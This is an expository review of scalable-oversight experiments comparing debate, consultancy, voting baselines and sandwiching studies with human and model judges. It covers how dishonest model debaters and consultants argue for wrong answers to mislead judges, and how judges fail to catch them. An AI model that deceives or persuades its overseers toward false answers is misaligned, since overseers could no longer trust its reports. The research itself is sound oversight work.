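Showing the judge everything is a stronger test of the judge's reasoning. In 2024, Michael said that debate still lacked good results on tasks without a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has since reported some, using model judges that could see the whole programming or logic problem and the proposed answer. In the three pairings of models where a critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.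 In the other two pairings, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. All these judges were models, so we don't know from these results whether people would do the same checking.

### Debate against consultancy

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were members of the New York University (NYU) debate team, and six belonged to the research team. In some sessions GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human.

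| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

Debate between people raised judges' accuracy about 34 points above a baseline of 50%. Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge with full access to the story would score about 92.5%, since some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. By that estimate, debate closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and full access.

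Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), though it remained significant after adjusting for differences between judges. Judges may have done better in debates partly because they had more practice with them, since the consultancies didn't start until June, when participants had already been doing debates for months. The consultants were also assigned an answer to argue for, so the lead doesn't show that debate beats asking an expert who is trying to be right.

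The judges' errors give some idea of what they contributed. Michael and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict in the sessions with human debaters and consultants, roughly 25 for each protocol, and noted the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The information was more often available in debates. The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the failed debates, and in 33% stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after switching sides. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

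Some of these mistakes look easy to prevent, for example by making judges wait one more round after they change their mind. Stronger models would leave out less evidence as debaters, but they would also defend wrong answers more skilfully, so their effect on the score is hard to predict.

Michael and colleagues give several reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. In the later experiment, by Michael and colleagues, debates could continue for as long as the judge wanted, so a debater always had to expect a reply. Judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debaters because they could not search the story. Not having the story also lowers the baseline accuracy from about 68% to about 50%, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments add little for people who already have the story and the best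 quotations, while Michael and colleagues found that people with neither can learn a lot from two debaters, and more than from one consultant who may be lying.

### When the models argue too badly to mislead anyone

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage over consultancy, possibly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because they found it easier to recognise its clumsy lies than to trust its honest arguments. GPT-4 also quoted less and repeated itself. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text had already appeared, compared with 3% in debates between people.

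Researchers at NYU had the same problem when they tried to replace the hidden text with a real gap in expertise. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged questions about code. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. Nothing was hidden from them and they could search the web, but they lacked the knowledge to work through the code with confidence.

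In each pilot, five judges did two debates and two consultancies each. The first pilot used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and judges were right in eight of the ten debates and all ten consultancies. For the second, the researchers chose much harder questions and switched to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Samples this small can't show that consultancy is better than debate.

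The transcripts show that the judges did so well because the models defending wrong answers argued badly. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", so the correct answer for the input "Hello world" was zero. A consultant assigned to defend the answer "one" appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and the judge took this as a sign that the consultant had no real evidence. Other models contradicted themselves or admitted that their answer was implausible.

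Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions implied misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer halfway through. The researchers gave it a doctored step-by-step record of the program's run to make the wrong answer easier to defend, but this helped only a little. On the harder questions, the models defending the right answer also made many mistakes. The researchers dropped the project in that form, but they did not count it as evidence against debate, because their models were never persuasive enough to test it.

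Consultancy was included partly as a check on the experiment itself. If an unopposed model arguing for the wrong answer can't mislead the judge, the judge doesn't need protection from it, and the experiment doesn't test oversight. Any comparison between debate and consultancy should therefore report the judge's accuracy against dishonest consultants separately from the overall consultancy score. In the second coding pilot, the judges' average confidence implies that only two of the ten consultants were defending a wrong answer, so the nine correct verdicts provide very little evidence about whether the judges could resist deception.

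Michael and colleagues' sessions with human consultants come closer to passing this check than their sessions with GPT-4, but judges facing a dishonest human consultant were still right 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. A stricter check is whether a dishonest model can push judges below their unaided accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in Liu and colleagues' quiz, lowering people's accuracy by 15 points, compared with eight for human persuaders who were paid for success. The unconvincing lies in the coding pilots were therefore a limitation of the particular models and prompts used, and later experiments can test judges against more convincing liars.

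## Measuring what the models achieve without a judge

Gain over deferral compares the assisted judge with the model answering alone, so it depends on how the experimenter gets the model to answer. In one experiment, a model's accuracy on the same maths problems rose from 26% to 61% when it could review its own work. An experimenter who uses the lower figure for model-alone accuracy may credit the judge with accuracy the model would have reached alone.

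### From one direct answer to a vote

The weakest baseline is usually a single direct answer. The experimenter gives the model the question and the options, with no examples and no room for reasoning, and records its choice. If the debaters can read a story that is hidden from the judge, the model should also have the story for this baseline, because a judge who defers to the model benefits from its having read the story.

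A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples to show the model what kind of answer the experimenter wants. These examples may not help much, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant improvement when they gave six to model judges.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets a model work through a problem before it answers. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether another model's solution was correct. Thirteen of them gave verdicts both immediately and after reasoning. On maths, eight of the 13 did better without reasoning, perhaps because they had the reference answer and only needed to compare it with the solution. On general tasks, eight did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% when it judged solutions to a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. An experimenter therefore has to test a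 model both ways to find its best score.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is often stronger still. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ, and the most common answer is used as the final one. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites the work that introduced the method, which reported a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

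If each answer to a two-option question has a 60% chance of being right and the answers are independent, the majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time. If each answer has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 27% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy when the model is inconsistent but usually right, and reduces it when the model is usually wrong.

The gain varies a lot between tasks. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, from 72.0% to 76.9% over seven benchmarks. On one benchmark the gain was almost 18 points, and on another it was less than one.

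### Models that debate and then vote

The most elaborate baseline is model-only debate. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Unlike in judged debate, the models aren't assigned opposing answers. Because this takes many model calls, a fair comparison uses a vote without debate that takes the same number of calls.

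*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made that comparison with 23 small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the alternative was a vote over nine independent answers, which used the same budget. The debates corrected more answers than they spoiled, and debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 points on MMLU. But it had no measurable advantage over the vote on either benchmark, and the vote was 2.3 points better on a set of common-sense questions. *Debate or Vote* likewise found that voting alone accounted for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate.

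A model may even do better alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions when it only reviewed its own answers, but 60.7% when copies of it debated.

Laddha and colleagues found that voting and debate did little to help models judge solutions. Their best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best vote among three judges reached only 89.61%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Every debate scored lower than its strongest member did alone. The best debate, between copies of Qwen3-4B, reached 87.0%, against 87.8% for a single copy. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can persuade a model that was right. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters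 and could see the reference answer, so larger models judging open questions might behave differently.

Debate did outperform voting in *MADIAVE* (2025), where OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) inferred product attributes that listings only implied. With ten calls each, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews two more comparisons. In one, a single call matched or beat five multi-agent designs when all had the same limit on reasoning text. In the other, debate scored 1.3 points above voting for the same computing time, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Changing the model mattered more in that second experiment. With every method tested, an 8-billion-parameter model scored below a single reasoned answer from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family.

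Model-only debate is therefore worth trying as a baseline, but these results give little reason to expect it to do much better than a vote. The choice of model may matter more than either method. If the experimenter has access to a stronger model than the one that helped the judge, the stronger model's direct answer may be the hardest baseline to beat.

### How a poor prompt makes the judge look better

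The 26% and 61% at the start of this section come from *The Cost of Consensus*, in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.6% on a difficult version of GSM8K with one direct answer and 61.0% when it could review its work over several rounds. Suppose a person uses this model on the same problems and scores 50%. The person seems to have added 24 points if the baseline is the direct answer, but to have lost 11 if the baseline is the model reviewing its own work.

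In a free conversation, it is easy to credit the person with a correction the model could have made without them. If the person asks "are you sure?" and the model finds its own error, the score goes up, but a script could have sent the same message. To measure what the person added, the experimenter should also run the model alone for the same number of replies, replacing the person's questions with a standard request to check its answer. Bowman and colleagues' finding that people working with a model beat the model alone needs the same comparison.

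Small changes in a prompt's wording can also lower the baseline. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy after reasoning fell from 87.6% to 75.7%. A person who scored 80% with the model's help would be about four points above the lower baseline but nearly eight points below the higher one. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a larger model, varied by less than half a point across six such instructions.

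The experimenter can also make the baseline too high, for instance by trying 50 prompts on the test questions and reporting the best score. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of questions avoids this.

The right baseline depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If the judge saw one answer from the model, the figure to subtract is the model's accuracy when it gives one answer, because a judge who always deferred would have scored the same. But a company deciding whether it needs the judge could instead pay for nine answers and take a vote, probably for less than the cost of a person's time. A judge who beats deferral might still not be worth employing if the vote is as accurate. Reporting both comparisons adds little expense, since neither requires more human participants.

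### Why assigned answers remove the deferral baseline

In assigned consultancy, a judge who always defers to the consultant scores 50%, however accurate the model is on its own. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge has no single answer to defer to. A judge who scores 75% has done better than one who always defers to the consultant, but the model might have scored 90% if the experimenter had asked it the question directly.

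Julian Michael defended this design in a reply to Roger (2024), whose post *Open consultancy* had criticised it. He argued that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can get 90% by deferring to it "while not supervising it at all". A judge cannot do this in a debate with assigned sides, so accuracy under the two protocols would not be comparable, because one judge would start with much more information than the other. Starting both at 50% makes it easier to see how much useful information each protocol gives the judge. Michael did not recommend the even split for answering questions in practice.

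The even split also provides more wrong answers to study. Suppose an experimenter runs 200 sessions with a model that is right 90% of the time. Only 20 of them will test whether the judge can catch an error. If the judge catches half, the margin of error on that figure is about 22 percentage points. If the experimenter instead assigns the wrong answer in half the sessions, 100 of them will test this, and the margin falls to about 10 points.

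But good results under an even split can hide a loss in ordinary use. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human consultants, judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If exactly half the consultants were dishonest, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Now suppose the same judges met consultants who were right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be:

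0.90 × 88% + 0.10 × 60% = 85.2%

These judges beat deferral by 24 points under the even split, but with the more accurate consultants they would score about five points below it.

Even this calculation assumes that judges behave the same way in both settings, and they probably wouldn't. Someone who knows that a consultant is usually right has good reason to trust it more and check it less. Recchia and colleagues point out that random assignment cannot test this effect, which is one of the main worries about human oversight. They want researchers to consider open consultancy as a baseline, because it gives the judge the answer the model would actually give. They also knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had outperformed human judges in open consultancy with a leading model.

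### The dispute over open consultancy

Roger's proposal went further than the version Recchia and colleagues used, because training would also reward the consultant for convincing the judge. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, even a deceptive consultant would learn to choose true answers. After training, the experimenter defers to the consultant, taking its choice as the final answer without a judge, although the consultant's training depended on one.

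Roger also argued that consultancy can beat debate if the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is largely unpredictable. In a debate, the judge will often prefer the false argument, so accuracy will be close to 50%. A consultant that has to choose before it knows how the judge will react does best by choosing the true answer every time.

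Akbir Khan, first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. He could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who heard only one might accept it, while a judge in a debate would compare the two. If the false argument is more convincing, a deceptive consultant that chooses its own answer will always choose the false answer. Random assignment would at least make it defend the true answer half the time.

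Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when, and on which tasks, the exchange of arguments starts to matter. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY if the consultant were trained as he described.

An even split is the better way to compare two protocols or to measure how often judges catch wrong answers, but it can't show whether the judge improves on the model. An experimenter who wants to claim that the judge does has to let the model choose its answer, or at least record what it would have chosen. Michael could imagine that, once models chose their own answers, consultancy would close much of its gap with debate during training, or that the two protocols would fail on different questions.

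### Nine tasks with model judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest early comparison of these protocols in 2024. They used nine tasks, each with 128 two-option questions, and made about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, served as debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). All four are now several generations old.

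Three of the tasks were extractive, meaning that the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One was QuALITY, and another had yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text. Five tasks were closed, with no hidden text. These were MMLU, GPQA without the explanations, logic puzzles, school maths problems, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The ninth task was multimodal, with college-level questions about images that everyone could see. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so it was the only judge for that task.

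Judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy on all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues considered this encouraging but called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also had each judge answer the questions directly, without the debate or the hidden text. The table compares judges' accuracy after a debate with the accuracy of those direct answers.

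| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the multimodal task, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

The clearest gains came on the extractive tasks, where the debates gave judges facts from the hidden text. But all four judges, even the weak ones, did better when they could read the text themselves than when they relied on two strong debaters quoting from it. On the closed tasks, the most informative judges are GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were weaker than the debaters but not hopeless. GPT-3.5 improved, while Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve measurably. The GPT-3.5 result is only just significant, and Kenton and colleagues made enough comparisons that one result at that level could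 be chance.

The judges seem to have made little use of the back-and-forth. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Letting the debaters draft four versions of each argument and use the most persuasive did not help much either. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who did this paid less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which was probably better than their own.

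Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical mistake, though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. In six of the 12 debates about TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer. Better debaters would not have prevented most of the errors on the logic puzzles, since the debate already contained the correction.

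Kenton and colleagues suggest that results might improve if models were trained to judge debates, an unfamiliar task because developers train and select models mainly on direct questions. They also caution that they trained neither the judges nor the debaters for debate, even though the theoretical argument for accurate verdicts applies only after such training.

### Comparing the judges with the model's own answers

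Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy using sessions they had already run. The consultant had argued for both answers to every question, so they kept the sessions in which its assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The judge did not know that the consultant was defending its own answer.

They did something similar with the debates. In each one, they used the label "protagonist" for the debater defending the answer the model would have given by itself. They call this open debate, although the transcripts are the same as before. The label lets them count how often the judge sided with the model's own answer and check whether that answer was right.

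The consultant's own answer was right on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the multimodal ones. These are the deferral scores, which a judge could have reached by always accepting the consultant's answer without reading the arguments.

In the first version of Kenton and colleagues' paper, weak judges in open consultancy did no better on closed tasks than they did alone. Roger called this surprising in an online discussion, because simply trusting the consultant would have given the judges a higher score. His comment led Kenton and colleagues to find a bug in their code. To decide which sessions counted as open consultancy, they had used the weak judge's direct answers instead of the consultant's. The consultant was therefore defending the answer the judge would have chosen anyway, which would explain why the judge's accuracy hardly changed.

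Kenton and colleagues corrected the figures in July 2024. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy scored roughly as high as the consultant alone, so their gain over deferring to it was about zero. Debate accuracy did not change, so open consultancy was now more accurate than open debate on extractive tasks. On closed tasks, weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the strongest judge did about equally well with both.

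Debate falls short of the deferral scores on extractive and closed tasks. On extractive tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 was right 88% of the time when it read the text itself, and less often when it judged a debate without the text. On closed tasks, it was right 84% of the time when it answered directly, and less often after a debate. Weaker judges were generally less accurate than Gemini Pro 1.5, so they probably fell further below the deferral scores. On the multimodal task, the judge's accuracy after a debate did not differ significantly from the model's own.

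As Michael's argument implies, this comparison puts debate at a disadvantage, since the judge was never told which answer the model preferred. Kenton and colleagues also defended using the judge's verdict, saying they were studying the feedback a model would receive in training. But someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask Gemini Pro 1.5 directly than to have any of these judges decide a debate between two copies of it.

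In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the consultant was right and did badly when it was wrong, because they found it about equally convincing either way. The overall scores don't show this large difference. Scepticism can only lower the accuracy of a judge like this. If it accepted 90% of the consultant's answers on extractive tasks, whether right or wrong, it would score 0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 10% = 80.4%, almost eight points below the 88% it would get by accepting all of them.

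In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Under the break-even condition, each percentage point that judges lose on right answers in extractive tasks cancels out a gain of 7.3 points on wrong ones, compared with about 5.3 points in closed tasks and 2.4 in the multimodal task. On extractive tasks, the gain on wrong answers was too small to offset the loss on right ones. But Kenton and colleagues consider noticing the stronger model's errors the judge's most important job in training.

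Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with assigned consultancy. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant defended a right answer, but did worse in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. This is probably because the consultant chooses wrong answers only on hard questions, while an experimenter assigns them on easy questions too. Assigned consultancy therefore probably overestimates how often a judge would catch the model's own mistakes.

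## Testing what people added in sandwiching experiments

In the first sandwiching experiment, people who talked to a model scored about ten points higher than the model did alone. They therefore did better than they would have by deferring to it, unlike the model judges in Kenton and colleagues' debates. But on one of the experiment's two tasks, people could have reached the same score without checking any of the model's reasoning. And in most later experiments, people have scored lower than the model helping them.

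### Ten participants and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic built and that is now many generations old. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. On QuALITY, they had five minutes per question and could search the story themselves, while the assistant had the whole text.

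The assistant did not see the question until the participant typed it in. Participants could reset the conversation, which cleared the assistant's memory but left the old messages on their own screen, and then ask the same thing again to see whether the answer changed. The instructions for QuALITY warned participants that they would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked for the answer.

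In each group, one person did far better than the others without the model. On MMLU this person scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY the scores were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues left both high scorers out of the results, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

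Leaving them out fits the design, but it lowers judge-alone accuracy. With all five included, the unassisted averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The speed-reader, working alone, beat the 86% that the other four reached by using the model and pooling their answers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to notice when the model fails to help.

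Participants saw the right answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible in real oversight. Bowman and colleagues included this feedback so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% on average between the first half and the second. But they may have learned early on how far to trust the model, and on what kinds of question. Participants answered without the model last, so any practice effect would have raised their unassisted scores and reduced the measured uplift.

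| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, answers pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, direct answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five worked examples | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or careful readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

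In the strongest model-alone condition, the model reasoned through each question 20 times. A second model, trained to predict which outputs people prefer, picked the best attempt, and the first model based its answer on that attempt. On MMLU, the first model was also given five worked examples.

The uplift for individuals was 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Their gain over deferring to the model was about 18 points on both tasks if the baseline is the model's direct answer, but about 10 points if it is the best of 20.

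A 10-point gain is probably too large to be chance. The margin of error on the four participants' average would be about four points if their answers to the same question were independent, and a little over eight if all four always gave the same answer. Every participant also scored above 71% with the model, which is higher than any model-alone score. But four people per task are too few to show how well others would do.

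It is less clear that the 10 points came from the participants' judgement. They found that simple, systematic prompts, such as asking separately whether each option was true, led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer by itself. Bowman and colleagues suggest that researchers could automate such prompts. If so, a model-alone condition that used them would have closed some of the gap.

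The experiment also can't show how often people corrected the model or wrongly overruled it, so r and s in the break-even condition are unknown. Participants answered different questions with and without the model's help, and the model-alone scores come from the full question sets rather than the 100 questions that participants answered with help.

### Comparing pooled people with a single model

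Bowman and colleagues also pooled the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. Their headline uplift of "up to 36 points" is the difference between pooled answers with and without the model on QuALITY. For individuals, the difference is 28 points.

The pooled answers of four people, each with a separate conversation, should be compared with the pooled answers of several model runs. The best-of-20 condition selects one of 20 lines of reasoning instead of pooling their answers. On QuALITY, the pooled participants scored 19 points above best-of-20, but some of that lead may come from pooling rather than from anything the people did. Comparing individuals with best-of-20 is safer, since the model gets 20 attempts and the person gets one conversation.

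On MMLU, pooling added nearly nine points for people alone but less than three for people with the model. On QuALITY, it added one point for people alone and nine for people with the model. A possible explanation for the MMLU result is that people know different exam facts, so pooling helps until they all consult the same model and pick up the same mistakes. On QuALITY, people alone were often guessing. With the model, they may have found different parts of the story, so their remaining errors overlapped less.

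Participants' notes fit this explanation. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and searched the story to see if they were real. When the model paraphrased instead, it often mentioned a name or object they could look up. They could check its claims against the story on QuALITY, but on MMLU they had only their own knowledge and the model's consistency to judge by.

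With the model's help, people's average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. For 84 questions, the pooled answer reached the highest possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims.

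### Longer conversations went with more errors

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that participants sent more messages on the MMLU questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5; p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent no messages at all. If people improved on the model by questioning it, one might expect longer conversations to produce better answers. Participants were also less accurate on questions for which they had reset the conversation at least once, although resetting was meant to help them catch the model's mistakes.

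Bowman and colleagues had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues found a larger difference in that data, where participants sent 3.6 messages on questions they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference with either model.

Recchia and colleagues think this fits the answer-or-defer rule, by which people answer the questions they know the answers to and defer to the model on the rest. They argue that the rule would have helped little on QuALITY because the stories were unfamiliar.

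However, the transcripts are weak evidence for the rule, because hard questions probably lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, even if each extra message helps. Participants also sent four or five messages on average, while a person who deferred would need only one, so at least some of them were doing more than the rule requires.

### How far the answer-or-defer rule goes

The scores in the table allow a rough check of the rule. Suppose participants know the answer to a share k of the MMLU questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unassisted accuracy is then:

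k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572

This gives k ≈ 0.43. Now suppose they keep their answers to the questions they know and accept the model's direct answer to all the others. The model is right 57.2% of the time, so their assisted accuracy is:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The rule therefore gives about 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%, so they could have achieved the whole 18-point uplift without evaluating any arguments.

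On QuALITY, "knowing" an answer has to mean being able to find it in five minutes without help. An unassisted accuracy of 48.6% gives k ≈ 0.31, and deferring on the rest to a model that is right 59.2% of the time would give a total accuracy of about 72%. Participants scored 76.8%, almost five points more. Checking quotations against the story may have let them catch some of the model's errors, though the gap could also be chance.

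The close match on MMLU depends on several assumptions, including that people either know an answer or have no idea. But people can often rule out an option or two. If their guesses were right 40% of the time, k would be only 0.29 and the rule would give 69.5%. The remaining six points would need another explanation, such as good questioning.

Another assumption is that the errors are independent, so the model does equally well on questions people know and those they don't. If the model were right on only 50% of the questions people didn't know, the rule would give about 71.5%.

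The result also depends on which measure of model accuracy is used. The model could explain its reasoning in conversation, so its best-of-20 score may be a better estimate of how often it was right. With that score, the rule gives about 80% on MMLU, more than participants achieved, and about 77% on QuALITY, almost exactly what they achieved. The calculation shows that deferral could account for the gains on MMLU, and perhaps on both tasks, but not that it did.

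If people did follow the rule, their advantage will disappear as models improve. Under the same assumptions, the gain over deferral is:

k + (1 − k)·a − a = k·(1 − a)

With k = 0.43, the gain is 18 points when the model's accuracy, a, is 57.2%, 4.3 points at 90% and 0.4 points at 99%. The real gains at higher accuracy would probably be even smaller, because a stronger model rarely gets wrong the questions people can answer.

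### Questions that people could not already answer

Recchia and colleagues' experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo used questions hard enough to make the rule useless. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question. They received the tips that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, such as resetting the conversation to cross-examine the model.

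Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than they would have by accepting its answers. This was true both of those who only talked to the model (69%) and of those who also read a one-turn debate with one argument for each option (73%).

This experiment does allow an estimate of how often people corrected the model. Each participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right, or 18%. Because the model was right 75% of the time, the first rate would have had to be three times the second for participants to match the model's accuracy, but it was only about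 twice as high.

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations that ended in a correction. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking about it in several ways. The other 12 included cases where participants had learned nothing useful or had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. So skilful questioning explains at most 40 corrections, or about one in five of the model's errors.

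Participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most, and their confidence moved less towards the model's answer. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' finding that model judges reject more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy. But the result was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

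The researchers also tested whether a model could reproduce what the participants did. They showed gpt-3.5-turbo a transcript from each participant and told it to question itself in the same way on 72 new questions, on which it would otherwise score 75%. It reached 84.9% when it imitated one participant whose conversations were unusually long. That was the best result from 192 participants, so luck probably contributed. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges mostly gave the model more steps to reconsider its answers, much as written reasoning does.

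### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Seven minutes with a chatbot may be too little for a fair test, so Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each over several weeks, and paid them about $17.50 per question. The questions covered much the same fields as before. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

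People with these research questions were right 73% of the time, people without them 74%, and the model alone 75%. Despite hours of research, neither group did better than it would have by copying the model's answer.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose when they read it and again after their research. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. When participants found nothing that contradicted the answer, they often took that as proof it was right. One, who had accepted a wrong answer about a medical condition, wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

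Some increase in confidence is reasonable. If a model is usually right, and a search that might have exposed an error finds nothing, the answer is a little more likely to be true. But these searches were not very likely to expose errors. Domain experts reviewed the research questions for the model's 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39% of the questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, or 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A person could therefore follow the list carefully and become more confident without finding any relevant evidence.

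A comparison group of only ten people researched the same questions online without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, which suggests that the uplift from the model was about zero. If the errors of these people and the model had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 7% of questions, and someone who always knew which to believe could have scored 93%. Their errors probably overlapped more than that, but people who had both the web and the model's answer did no better than people who had only one of them.

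The ten people's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with four to six in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the model's answer first moves everyone's accuracy towards the model's, which helps people who are poor at research and holds back those who are good at it. But the experimenters did not assign the ten at random, and ten people are too few to show whether this is true.

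The research questions may even have lowered scores at first. Among the first 67 participants, people who received them scored 72% and people who did not scored 74%, a small but significant difference. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop early if they thought more searching was pointless. This may be due to the new rules or to the smaller sample.

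Recchia and colleagues say that their null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple forms of help, not a debate with several rounds, and all the questions had only two options. The research questions were of mediocre quality. Expert judges or easier questions might have led to different results.

### When people fail to get the model's best answer

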